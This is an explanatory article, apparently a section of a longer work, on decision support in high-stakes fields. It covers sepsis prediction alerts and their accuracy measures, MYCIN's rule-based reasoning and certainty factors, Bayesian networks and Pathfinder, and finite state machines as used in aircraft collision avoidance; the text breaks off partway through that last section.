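# AI decision support in high-stakes decisions: expert systems, finite state machines, inference engines and neural networks

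## What is machine decision support, and what makes a decision high-stakes?

A decision support system is software that gives information or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Doctors, pilots, air traffic controllers, power grid operators and military commanders use such systems. Some systems apply rules that specialists wrote, some compute a score from patterns in past cases, and some answer questions in ordinary prose.

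A hospital sepsis alert is a typical case. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure due to infection, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's *International Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock 2026* (2026) put its toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million related deaths a year. Early treatment matters, but the early signs resemble those of many milder illnesses, so hundreds of American hospitals run a prediction model inside the electronic patient record. One common model comes from the records company Epic Systems, which counted 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Every 15 minutes the software computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient. When the score passes the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert prompts the clinician to consider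 treating for sepsis.

### Advice and action

The alert doesn't affect the patient until the clinician acts. She can examine him, order a blood culture, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert. If the software started antibiotics automatically whenever the score passed the threshold, it would use the same model and make the same errors, but nobody would be able to catch them before treatment began. The clinician may still miss errors, because people tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias.

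Machines can also support a decision to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A machine can take on any of these, wholly or in part. In the sepsis case, the record system gathers blood pressures and laboratory results, the model analyses them, and the clinician chooses and acts. A product that also filled in an antibiotic order for her to sign would be doing much of the choosing, yet its makers could still truthfully call it decision support. Some designers deliberately stop short of that. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in the control room of an electricity transmission operator,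 which presents evidence for and against several courses of action instead of a single recommendation.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the scheme as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. Jamieson and Skraaning accept the criticism that such models, which rest on theories of how people process information, may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. That is a good reason not to use the four stages to predict behaviour, but they are still useful for describing what a product does and what it leaves to the person.

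Someone at the hospital sets the alert threshold long before a patient arrives. That choice determines roughly how many cases the software will miss and how many people it will flag unnecessarily. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency-department alert intended to catch 80% of cases. An earlier attempt had raised so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged, so the team chose a threshold to limit false alarms, and the alert caught 76%. The doctor at the bedside may have had no part in choosing the threshold.

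### What makes the decision high-stakes, and hard

A decision is high-stakes when an error can cause grave harm that is hard to undo. Such a decision can still be easy. Failing to stop at a red light can kill someone, but nearly everyone stops. People turn to machine advice when a high-stakes decision is also difficult.

One feature of high-stakes decisions is that the two possible errors do different harm. Missing sepsis can kill the patient. Treating a patient who does not have sepsis gives him drugs he does not need and, over many patients, breeds resistant bacteria. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) therefore vary their recommendations with the likelihood of disease. Doctors should give antimicrobials immediately, ideally within one hour, if sepsis is probable or the patient may be in septic shock. If sepsis is only possible and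 there is no shock, they have up to three hours and should investigate rapidly first. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, they should withhold antimicrobials and keep monitoring the patient. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit, described this in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* as a move away from a strict one-hour instruction towards a more risk-based approach. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for all of these timings as very low, so how it weighed the two errors is largely a judgement.

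The errors also differ in how reversible they are. A doctor can stop an unnecessary antibiotic the next day, and under the guidelines she should do so once she finds another cause of the illness. She cannot undo a delay in treating sepsis, and many survivors have lasting new physical, cognitive or mental health problems.

High-stakes decisions often leave little time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint on three hospitals around Boston, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the median correct alert from the Epic model came two hours before sepsis set in. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that controllers of railways, air traffic and power grids work under similar pressure, with conflicting goals and many possible interventions.

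Most grave events are also rare. Sepsis followed in 3.3% of the hospitalisations that Tuttle and colleagues examined, which makes it common compared with a mid-air collision or a national blackout. When events are rare, decision-makers have little experience of them and designers have few examples to test on. In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002) reviewed research on high-stakes, low-probability choices. They attributed the difficulty to the lack of precise probabilities and the complex way such decisions unfold, and held that it affects trained users of formal decision analysis as well as novices. The same problem arises in military planning. Drawing on studies for the German defence ministry, Tolk and Kunde (2010) observed in *Decision Support Systems* that mathematical methods offer most for routine decisions, while commanders most need help with unique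 ones. The NATO scheme they follow would let machines take over decisions where "to know is to decide" and leave complex decisions to the commander, with machine support.

The last difficulty is telling whether an alert was right. Suppose a patient gets antibiotics after an alert and recovers. The alert may have saved him, or he may never have had sepsis. Records often can't show which, because the usual definition of a sepsis case depends on what the staff did. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ trouble. Their count therefore missed untreated cases, and an alert that prompted a culture and antibiotics could help make a patient count as septic, which would make the alert look correct. Recorded sepsis rates did not change when the four health systems in their study switched to the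 new model. This is somewhat reassuring, but the older version had already been raising alerts at all four, so this was not a comparison with hospitals that had no alerts. Tuttle and colleagues avoided part of the problem because the software in their hospitals ran without showing clinicians its scores.

### The kinds of system

An expert system is a program that stores specialists' knowledge explicitly, usually as if-then rules, and reasons from it. The early sepsis alerts mentioned in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* used simple rules of this kind, flagging a patient if at least two of temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white-cell count were abnormal. A full expert system may hold hundreds of rules, along with an inference engine that applies them to the facts of a case and draws conclusions. Kaliardos and Hansman (1999) reported in *Semi-Structured Decision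 Processes* that expert systems had fallen short of the early hope that they would surpass specialists, and had proved most valuable as support for human decisions.

A finite state machine is a model with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for which input moves it from one state to another. A hospital sepsis alert that staff can mute is a small example. Its states might be "quiet", "alerting" and "muted". A high sepsis score moves it from quiet to alerting, a clinician's dismissal moves it to muted, and after eight hours it returns to quiet. An engineer can check every path through it because it has so few states.

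A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers from examples, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans usually uses a neural network. The Epic model is also a learned function, but of a different type. Its first version was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the patient's data into a value between 0 and 1. The second version combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct errors left by the earlier ones.

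A large language model is a neural network trained on text to produce text. A doctor can describe a patient in a paragraph and ask what else she should consider. The model answers in prose rather than with a score, so its right and wrong answers are harder to count.

These names refer to different kinds of things. An inference engine is part of an expert system. A finite state machine is a way to specify behaviour, and an engineer could write one for a lift, a cockpit warning or a treatment protocol. A neural network is a function produced by training. One product can contain all of them, and most products combine more than one. In the Epic alert, a learned function computes the score, an if-then rule compares it with the threshold, and at many hospitals a muting scheme decides whether the alert appears. Kaliardos and Hansman distinguished between the structured parts of such systems, whose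 steps the designer has prescribed in advance, and the unstructured parts, such as human judgement or a neural network, which the designer does not understand well enough to prescribe.

A mixture of methods can fail in ways that none of its components fails alone. Tuttle and colleagues measured how well the Epic scores separated patients about to develop sepsis from the rest, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When they evaluated each score individually, the AUC was 0.62. When they added an eight-hour mute after each alert, it fell to 0.53, even though the model was unchanged. They thought this was probably because patients developing sepsis often set off an alert too early, and the mute then hid the later alert that would have been on time.

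The word "inference" has two meanings. In an expert system it means drawing conclusions from rules and facts, but engineers who work with neural networks use it to mean running a trained network on new input, without stored rules. So an "inference engine" in a recent product description may just be software that runs neural networks quickly.

### The basic measures of accuracy

An alert that is either on or off has four possible outcomes, two right and two wrong. The table gives the results for 31,951 hospitalisations in the study by Tuttle and colleagues, with the threshold at 25, the value Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The figures for patients without sepsis are calculated from the study's reported specificity.

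| | Sepsis followed | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 hits | about 3,832 false alarms |
| No alert | 399 misses | about 27,070 correct silences |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system flags, here 650 of 1,049, or 62%. A case counted as flagged only if the score reached 25 within the eight hours before sepsis began. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged, here 87.6%. The base rate is how common the condition is among the cases the system sees, here 3.3%. The doctor wants to know how likely her patient is to have sepsis now that the alert has appeared. That probability depends on all three numbers, and a later section shows how to calculate it. In this study, about one alert in seven was correct.

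The percentage of correct answers is misleading when a condition is rare. By the counts in the table, the Epic model was correct for 86.8% of hospitalisations, while a system that never raised an alarm would have been correct for 96.7%. Specificity can likewise make a poor system look good. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of the first version in two county emergency departments, found that random alerts would have had similar specificity, and that patients without an alert would have been free of sepsis about as often.

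Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the patients' ages. In the Boston study, the second version caught 35% of cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69, using the same threshold. Its specificity fell from 99.2% in the younger group to 67.8% in the older one. At a hospital with an older population, the software would catch a larger share of cases but raise many more false alarms.

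The results also depend on the unit of analysis. The table treats each hospitalisation as one case, however many scores the software computed during it. The AUC was then 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a score within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The second count is closer to nurses' experience, because they see alerts one at a time and don't know how the stay will end.

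Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives a hundred patients a 30% risk, about thirty of them have the condition. A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. The Epic score runs from 0 to 100, but it is not a probability. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. A doctor who moved between those two systems would have to relearn what a score of 30 meant.

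Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it is used on. In April 2020, less than a month after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives distribution shift as a possible cause, since the new disease had changed the mix of patients. But more than a quarter of patients in hospital during the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for staff to answer.

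## How do expert systems and inference engines reach a recommendation?

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections. Medical and computer science researchers at Stanford began developing it in 1972, and later builders of expert systems copied much of its design. Its users faced a problem like the one behind a sepsis alert. A patient with bacterial meningitis needs drugs before the laboratory can identify the organism, so the doctor has to choose drugs that cover the likely organisms.

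The program stored specialists' knowledge as several hundred if-then rules, the "production rules" that Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) examined in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*. A separate inference engine applied the rules to each patient, so a specialist could correct a rule without rewriting the program. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) claimed that infectious disease experts could do this easily.

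### Working back from a goal

Each rule links evidence to a hypothesis and includes a number for the strength of the link. Here are three simplified rules with made-up numbers. The evidence in the staining rule comes from an example in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013; first published in 1986).

- Staining rule: if the organism is gram-positive (it keeps a purple dye in a standard laboratory stain) and grows in clumps, then it is *Staphylococcus* (0.6).
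- Catheter rule: if the infection entered through a catheter, then the organism is *Staphylococcus* (0.5).
- Tip-culture rule: if the catheter tip grows the same organism as the blood, then the infection entered through the catheter (1.0).

MYCIN's engine used backward chaining, which starts from a question, called the goal, and works back to the facts that would settle it. Suppose the goal is to find out whether the organism is *Staphylococcus*. The engine searches for rules with that conclusion and finds the staining rule and the catheter rule. The staining rule requires the organism's stain result, which no other rule can infer, so the program asks the doctor. If she answers "gram-positive", the program next asks whether the organism grows in clumps. If she answers "gram-negative", the rule fails and the program skips that question.

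The engine then tries the catheter rule, which depends on how the infection entered the body. The tip-culture rule can establish this route, so the engine makes finding it a temporary goal and prompts the doctor with a question about the culture. If she answers yes, the tip-culture rule establishes the route and the catheter rule applies, so two rules now support *Staphylococcus*. A real consultation nested many such goals inside one another.

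A backward-chaining system asks the doctor only questions that bear on an open goal. It doesn't put those questions in a sensible order, because their order depends on how the rules are stored. The first version of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, had this weakness. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) recall in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* that it worked through its rules in a fixed sequence. Their expert pathologist grew frustrated with questions that could not help him tell the remaining diseases apart, which was partly why the team gave up the rule-based approach.

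### Working forward from facts

Forward chaining runs in the other direction. When a new fact arrives, the engine compares it with the "if" parts of all the rules. It adds the conclusions of the matching rules to its list of facts, checks whether these satisfy any further rules, and stops when nothing new follows. With the three rules above, a positive tip culture from the laboratory would establish the route of infection and then support *Staphylococcus*. Forward chaining suits monitoring, where data arrive continuously and nobody has asked a question. The early rule-based sepsis alerts work this way.

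Rules can also conflict. One rule may recommend penicillin for a type of meningitis while another forbids it for a patient with a penicillin allergy. When several rules match at once, a forward-chaining engine needs a conflict resolution policy to choose among them. The author of the rules can rank them in advance. The engine can also choose the rule that uses the newest facts, or the one with the most conditions, on the theory that a more specific rule fits the case better.

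These policies are easy to program but can be medically wrong. A policy that favors the more specific rule would choose a penicillin rule with four conditions about the organism over an allergy rule with one condition, even though the allergy should take priority. Whoever sets the policy is therefore making a clinical decision, even if it looks like an engineering detail.

To identify the organism, MYCIN applied every relevant rule and combined their numbers instead of choosing between the rules. It chose drugs in a separate step, looking for ones that would cover the likely organisms and checking them against the patient's allergies, age, pregnancy and other reasons to avoid a drug.

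### Asking "why?" and "how?"

The engine keeps a record of the rules it has tried, and MYCIN used this record to explain its reasoning. When the program prompted the doctor for information about the catheter tip, she could type "why" instead of answering. The program would then display the tip-culture rule, which it was trying to apply, and she would see that her answer bears on the route of infection. A second "why" would display the catheter rule, one level higher, and show that the route bears on the identity of the organism.

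"How" works in the other direction. After the program has concluded that the organism is probably *Staphylococcus*, the doctor can ask how it reached that conclusion, and it lists the staining rule and the catheter rule. If she then asks how it established the route of infection, it shows the tip-culture rule and her own answer.

These explanations are accurate in that they show the rules that produced the conclusion. A doctor who knows that the catheter was inserted after the fever began can see which step to reject. But the trace contains only what the author wrote into the rules, so it can't show missing rules and may not give the reasons behind existing ones. For example, a rule against giving tetracycline to young children may not mention that the drug stains growing teeth, and without that reason a doctor can't judge when an exception would be justified.

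### Certainty factors

The number attached to each MYCIN rule is a certainty factor. It runs from −1, where the evidence disproves the hypothesis, through 0, where it makes no difference, to 1, where it proves the hypothesis. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors CF1 and CF2, the engine combines them as

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1).

With the staining rule at 0.6 and the catheter rule at 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half of the remaining gap to 1. Applying the rules in the opposite order also gives 0.8.

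When one rule depends on another's conclusion, the engine multiplies their factors. If the tip-culture rule had established the route of infection with a factor of only 0.7, the catheter rule would have contributed 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the total would have been 0.74. When one rule supports a hypothesis and another counts against it, the engine adds the two factors, treating the opposing one as negative, and divides by 1 minus the smaller absolute value. Evidence of 0.8 for and 0.5 against gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

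A certainty factor measures a change in belief, and the probability after the change depends on the probability before it. A doctor who sees a factor of 0.8 will probably misread it as an 80% chance. MYCIN's creators defined a positive factor as the rise in probability divided by the largest rise possible, (p(H|E) − p(H)) / (1 − p(H)), where p(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and p(H|E) is the probability after it.

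This definition doesn't fit the way MYCIN combined factors, because it makes the result depend on the order of the evidence. Heckerman gives the example of a hypothesis with a starting probability of 40%, one piece of evidence worth 0.7 and another worth −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 82% and then falls to 41%. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, it falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. MYCIN's combination formulas give the same result in either order, so the program was computing something other than what its creators had defined.

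Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, identifies a quantity that does fit, the likelihood ratio (λ). This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If a positive certainty factor equals (λ − 1)/λ, MYCIN's formula for combining rules follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities given new evidence. A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplying their ratios, which gives 5, and a ratio of 5 converts back to a factor of 0.8.

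The two readings can give very different probabilities. Suppose 1% of similar patients have the disease, and the program reports a factor of 0.8. On the creators' definition, the patient's probability of having the disease is now about 80%. On the likelihood-ratio reading, her odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 5%. Heckerman notes that early in MYCIN's construction, the team elicited factors with vague questions, such as how strongly the evidence confirmed the hypothesis. The experts may well have used different readings for different rules.

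### When two rules share their evidence

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds independent information. Suppose the 0.5 rule had relied on the laboratory's preliminary report instead of the catheter, and the technician had written "probable staphylococcus" in that report after looking at the stained slide. The 0.6 from the staining rule already reflects that slide, so the report adds nothing and the total should remain 0.6, but MYCIN's formula would still give 0.8.

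If the program counts one slide twice, the error could change the treatment. When 20% of similar patients have *Staphylococcus*, a factor of 0.6 raises the probability to 38%, while the 0.8 produced by double counting raises it to 56%. A doctor who treats for an organism once its probability exceeds 50% would prescribe only in the second case.

According to Heckerman, the formula requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent among cases where the hypothesis is true, and also among cases where it is false. For example, among patients with *Staphylococcus*, and also among patients without it, knowing one finding must not change how likely the doctor is to see the other.

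The second half of the condition is very hard to meet when there are more than two possible diagnoses. Among patients without *Staphylococcus*, some have streptococci, some have gut bacteria and some have no infection. Two findings typical of streptococcal infection will tend to occur together in this mixed group, because the patients with streptococci tend to have both. The findings are then dependent in the group as a whole, even if they are independent within each disease. Heckerman concludes that certainty factors can require stronger assumptions than the older probability methods they were meant to improve on.

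Shortliffe, one of the model's inventors, came to accept much of this. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, describes the model's theoretical and practical limitations and recommends a representation based on probability.

INTERNIST-1, later renamed QMR, covered more than 600 diseases and about 4,000 findings in general internal medicine, and could consider several diseases in one patient. It scored each disease using the strength of its link to each finding, how often patients with the disease had the finding, and how important it was to explain the finding. Heckerman and colleagues report that this scheme, like MYCIN's, is mathematically equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. It made the same independence assumptions, though they were less visible.

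### Bayes' theorem and Bayesian networks

F. T. de Dombal's group at the University of Leeds used probabilities from the start. Their program helped surgeons diagnose acute abdominal pain and covered seven diagnoses, one of which was "non-specific" pain that needed no operation. The computer multiplied the base rate of each diagnosis by the probability of each of the patient's findings given that diagnosis. It then divided each result by the sum of all seven, so that the probabilities added up to 100%.

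In a series of patients at Leeds in 1971, 49% had non-specific pain and 28% had appendicitis. Suppose that a sign occurs in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain (these percentages are invented). Multiplying each condition's share of patients by the frequency of the sign gives 28 × 0.7 = 19.6 for appendicitis and 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 for non-specific pain, so appendicitis is twice as likely as non-specific pain in a patient with the sign. If the patient also has a second sign, present in 60% and 30% of the two groups, appendicitis becomes four times as likely.

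This method, called simple Bayes, assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that the findings are independent within each disease. The second assumption often fails. In some lymph-node diseases, for instance, a pathologist who finds abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) should strongly expect damage to the channels between them, but simple Bayes would count the two findings as separate evidence.

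A Bayesian network relaxes this assumption. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact, such as a disease or a test result, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends directly on the first. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values at the nodes that point to it. In the slide example, arrows would run from the slide to both the technician's report and the staining result, so the calculation would count the slide once.

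Networks also deal with competing causes, which rules handle badly. Heckerman and colleagues describe a patient who may have peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. Appendicitis can cause it, so a program might contain the rule "if peritonitis, then appendicitis (0.7)". The doctor then learns that the patient has vaginal bleeding, which suggests a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. That would also cause peritonitis, so peritonitis becomes more likely, but appendicitis becomes less likely because the pregnancy would account for the inflammation. When peritonitis becomes more likely, the rule can only make appendicitis more likely too.

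An example in Heckerman shows the size of the effect. Two neighbours call Mr Holmes to say his burglar alarm is ringing, but an earthquake can also set it off. Given the network's probabilities, the calls raise the chance that the alarm really sounded to 17% and the chance of a burglary from 0.01% to about 0.16%. When the radio then reports an earthquake, the chance that the alarm sounded rises to 73%, while the chance of a burglary falls to about 0.06%.

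### Pathfinder's route to a network

The Pathfinder team tried most of these methods on the same problem. After giving up rules, they built a version that used Dempster–Shafer theory, another way of combining degrees of support, and their expert was satisfied with its diagnoses. They then switched the program to simple Bayes without telling him, and after several cases he exclaimed that it had improved significantly. A later formal study found that simple Bayes agreed with the expert more often than either Dempster–Shafer or certainty factors did. Agreement with one expert is a narrow test, but the result weakened the claim that certainty factors were closer to the way specialists think.

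The final version of Pathfinder used a Bayesian network that covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features and needed over 14,000 probabilities. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (2016) found this version at least as accurate as the expert who had supplied its knowledge. Most of the improvement over simple Bayes came from letting the expert consider other features when he estimated each feature's probability. The gain was worth the extra work of building the network.

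Pathfinder chose its questions differently from MYCIN. For each feature the pathologist had not yet examined, it calculated how much examining that feature should improve the diagnosis on average, subtracted the cost of the examination, and suggested the feature with the highest result. Because it evaluated features one at a time, it could miss a pair that was useful only together.

The team deliberately did not let the program recommend a diagnosis. A patient might have a 90% chance of mononucleosis, which is benign, and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer with harsh treatment that works better if it starts early. Whether to treat now or wait depends on how the patient feels about the two possible errors. When the researchers replaced one patient's preferences with another's, the recommended diagnosis could change, but the suggested questions hardly did. The program therefore gave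 probabilities and questions, and left the decision to the doctors and the patient. MYCIN went further and recommended drugs.

### How the programs compared with doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors. A physician who did not know how the program worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

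| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where a treatable organism went uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

The five specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, too few to show that it was better. It seems to have prescribed about as well as specialists and much better than the student. It also prescribed sparingly, whereas the doctors who had treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

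The raters also disagreed with one another, so a score of 65% is not as low for an expert as it looks. In one case, most of them endorsed the drugs MYCIN prescribed for tuberculosis, but two called the same prescription unacceptable. In all three cases where a majority did not approve MYCIN's choice, it had prescribed penicillin alone and many raters wanted a different or broader combination.

The program may have done so well despite its faulty arithmetic partly because one antibiotic often covers several organisms. It could therefore overestimate the odds of one organism and still recommend the right drug. The same kind of error would matter in a program whose users act on the number itself.

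The trial also used only ten cases. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small number, but they report that tests on several hundred more confirmed the program's competence. People had already examined the patients and written the summaries, so the trial tested reasoning from findings but not collecting them.

Between January and December 1971, De Dombal's group tested their program live on 304 patients who arrived at the Leeds General Infirmary with acute abdominal pain. The program used the findings that the registrar, a mid-grade surgeon, recorded on first seeing each patient. The surgeons did not see its answer, and in most cases an operation later settled the diagnosis. The program's leading diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases. The most senior clinician to see each patient was correct in 79.6%, the registrars in 77.0% and the most junior surgeons in 72.2%.

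The senior clinicians had one advantage over the computer, because they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. Even so, the computer identified 84 of the 85 appendicitis cases, while the senior clinicians identified 75. Following the computer blindly would have led to six unnecessary operations, whereas the surgeons performed more than twenty. The surgeons also kept six patients with appendicitis under observation for over eight hours before operating. On these figures, the program would have reduced both missed cases and unnecessary operations, which changing the decision threshold alone cannot do.

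*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared results at eight centres before and after they introduced computer-aided diagnosis. The study covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors. The accuracy of initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

The study had no comparison hospitals without computers, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the computer's advice. Doctors using the system also had to record a fixed set of findings for every patient, and they got feedback on their diagnoses. In an earlier trial at Leeds, the doctors' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84% while the system was in use, then fell back when the feedback stopped. Collecting the right findings and learning the outcome may have helped as much as the computer's probabilities.

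### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN remained a research program. In 1976 Shortliffe and colleagues wrote that it needed further evaluation of its reliability and effectiveness before routine use. Three years later Yu and colleagues had good evidence on the quality of its advice, but it was still unclear whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost, how it would affect patients and who would be legally responsible.

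MYCIN was also awkward to use. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, which records a session from 1978, opens with instructions on which control keys delete a word or a line. The doctor had to type in the patient's history one answer at a time, because there was no electronic record for the program to read. A doctor with a very sick patient could get the same advice with less effort by telephoning a colleague.

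The programs that did reach practice required less of their users. At Leeds, clinicians filled in a form in plain English and read a printout. By 1992, about 200 pathologists were using Intellipath, a commercial version of Pathfinder. It came with a videodisc of microscope images to help them recognise the features in its questions. Pathologists work at a desk and usually have more time than a doctor on an emergency ward.

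### Getting knowledge in and keeping it current

Any hospital that adopted MYCIN would also have had to maintain it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* uses the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of turning an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base. This work was so slow and expensive that the difficulty became known as the knowledge-acquisition problem.

Experts know more than they can easily state, and they don't always mean the same thing by the same words. When the Pathfinder team asked what "rare" meant for a type of abnormal cell, one expert said one to five cells in a four-square-centimetre section, and another said one to ten. Four specialists had to negotiate definitions for such terms before the program could use them. Probabilities are even harder to specify. Some of the 14,000 in Pathfinder were around one in a million, far too small for anyone to estimate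 from experience.

The form of the rules adds to the difficulty. MYCIN's rules required doctors to judge how strongly a symptom points to a disease, which changes whenever the disease becomes more or less common. Doctors find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom. A Bayesian network can store those judgements and use Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely the disease is given a patient's symptoms.

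Medical knowledge also changes. After reports that methicillin could inflame the kidneys, doctors came to prefer nafcillin for staphylococcal infections, and someone had to update MYCIN's rules to match. In the 1979 trial, MYCIN's up-to-date rules gave it an advantage. For one case, they included a treatment that had appeared only in recent specialist journals. Without constant updates, MYCIN would have come to give outdated advice that still sounded confident.

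Adding a rule to an expert system can mean revising existing ones. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013), argue that uncertain rules, unlike certain ones, are rarely independent of one another. If a new rule uses evidence that overlaps with an old one, the old rule's certainty value is no longer right, and the program will not flag the error. Someone has to review the related rules each time, and the work grows with the size of the rule base.

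Even a well-maintained program fails on cases its rules don't cover. Eight of the 304 patients at Leeds had urgent conditions that were not on the program's list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a ruptured spleen, so the computer could not have diagnosed them whatever the data. A calculation that assumes the list is complete will still divide 100% among the listed diagnoses, and one of them may look nearly certain. De Dombal's group counted these patients as errors. If it had excluded the patients the program was not built for, it could have reported 94.9% accuracy instead of 91.8%.

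A specialist in the same position may at least notice that the case is odd, but a program needs an explicit test for that, and its designer has to foresee how a case might be odd.

### Rules today

Rule-based advice is still used mainly where the conditions are few and people can agree on them in advance. Prescribing software uses rules to warn about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines also have an if-then form, since they tie the timing of antimicrobials to how likely sepsis is. A hospital can easily program the timing, but someone has to judge whether sepsis is "probable", and hospitals increasingly use a learned model to help with that. The only part of the Epic alert that still works like an expert system is the rule that compares the model's score with a threshold.

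## What can a finite state machine advise, and how is it checked?

Nobody could list every consultation that MYCIN's several hundred rules might produce. A finite state machine as small as the sepsis alert with a mute is easy to check completely, but larger ones are harder. Engineers have specified the logic of TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system carried by airliners, as a state machine. Pilots have less than a minute to act on its advice.

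### A three-state collision adviser

A finite state machine has states, inputs, outputs, a start state and a transition function. The transition function gives the next state for every pair of current state and input, written δ(state, input) = next state.

Here is a toy machine that warns a pilot about one other aircraft. Every second it receives an estimate of the time until the two aircraft are closest. "Far" means more than 48 seconds, or that they are already moving apart. "Near" means more than 35 and up to 48 seconds, and "urgent" means 35 or less. The machine starts in the Clear state.

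| Current state | Output | Next state if far | Next state if near | Next state if urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | silence | Clear | Traffic alert | Climb |
| Traffic alert | "traffic" | Clear | Traffic alert | Climb |
| Climb | "climb" | Clear | Climb | Climb |

Suppose the readings are 60, 44, 34 and 37 seconds. The machine stays in Clear at 60, moves to Traffic alert at 44, moves to Climb at 34, stays there at 37, and returns to Clear after the aircraft pass each other. The readings of 44 and 37 seconds are both "near", but they produce different advice because the machine was in a different state each time. The designer made Climb persist so that a small fluctuation in the measurements can't cancel the advice during the manoeuvre.

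The machine stores only its current state, so these nine entries determine its whole behaviour. If the designer had forgotten a case, the table would have a blank, whereas a missing rule in an expert system leaves no such gap.

### How TCAS II decides

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. It then advises a manoeuvre, which the pilot flies.

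The FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains in its guide to the system that the main test is one of time. The time to closest approach, called tau, is roughly

τ = distance between the aircraft / speed at which they are closing.

Two airliners 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 40 seconds. At 300 knots, tau would be two minutes, and the same distance would be no cause for alarm. TCAS II does a similar calculation for altitude and alerts the pilot only if the aircraft fail both the distance and altitude tests.

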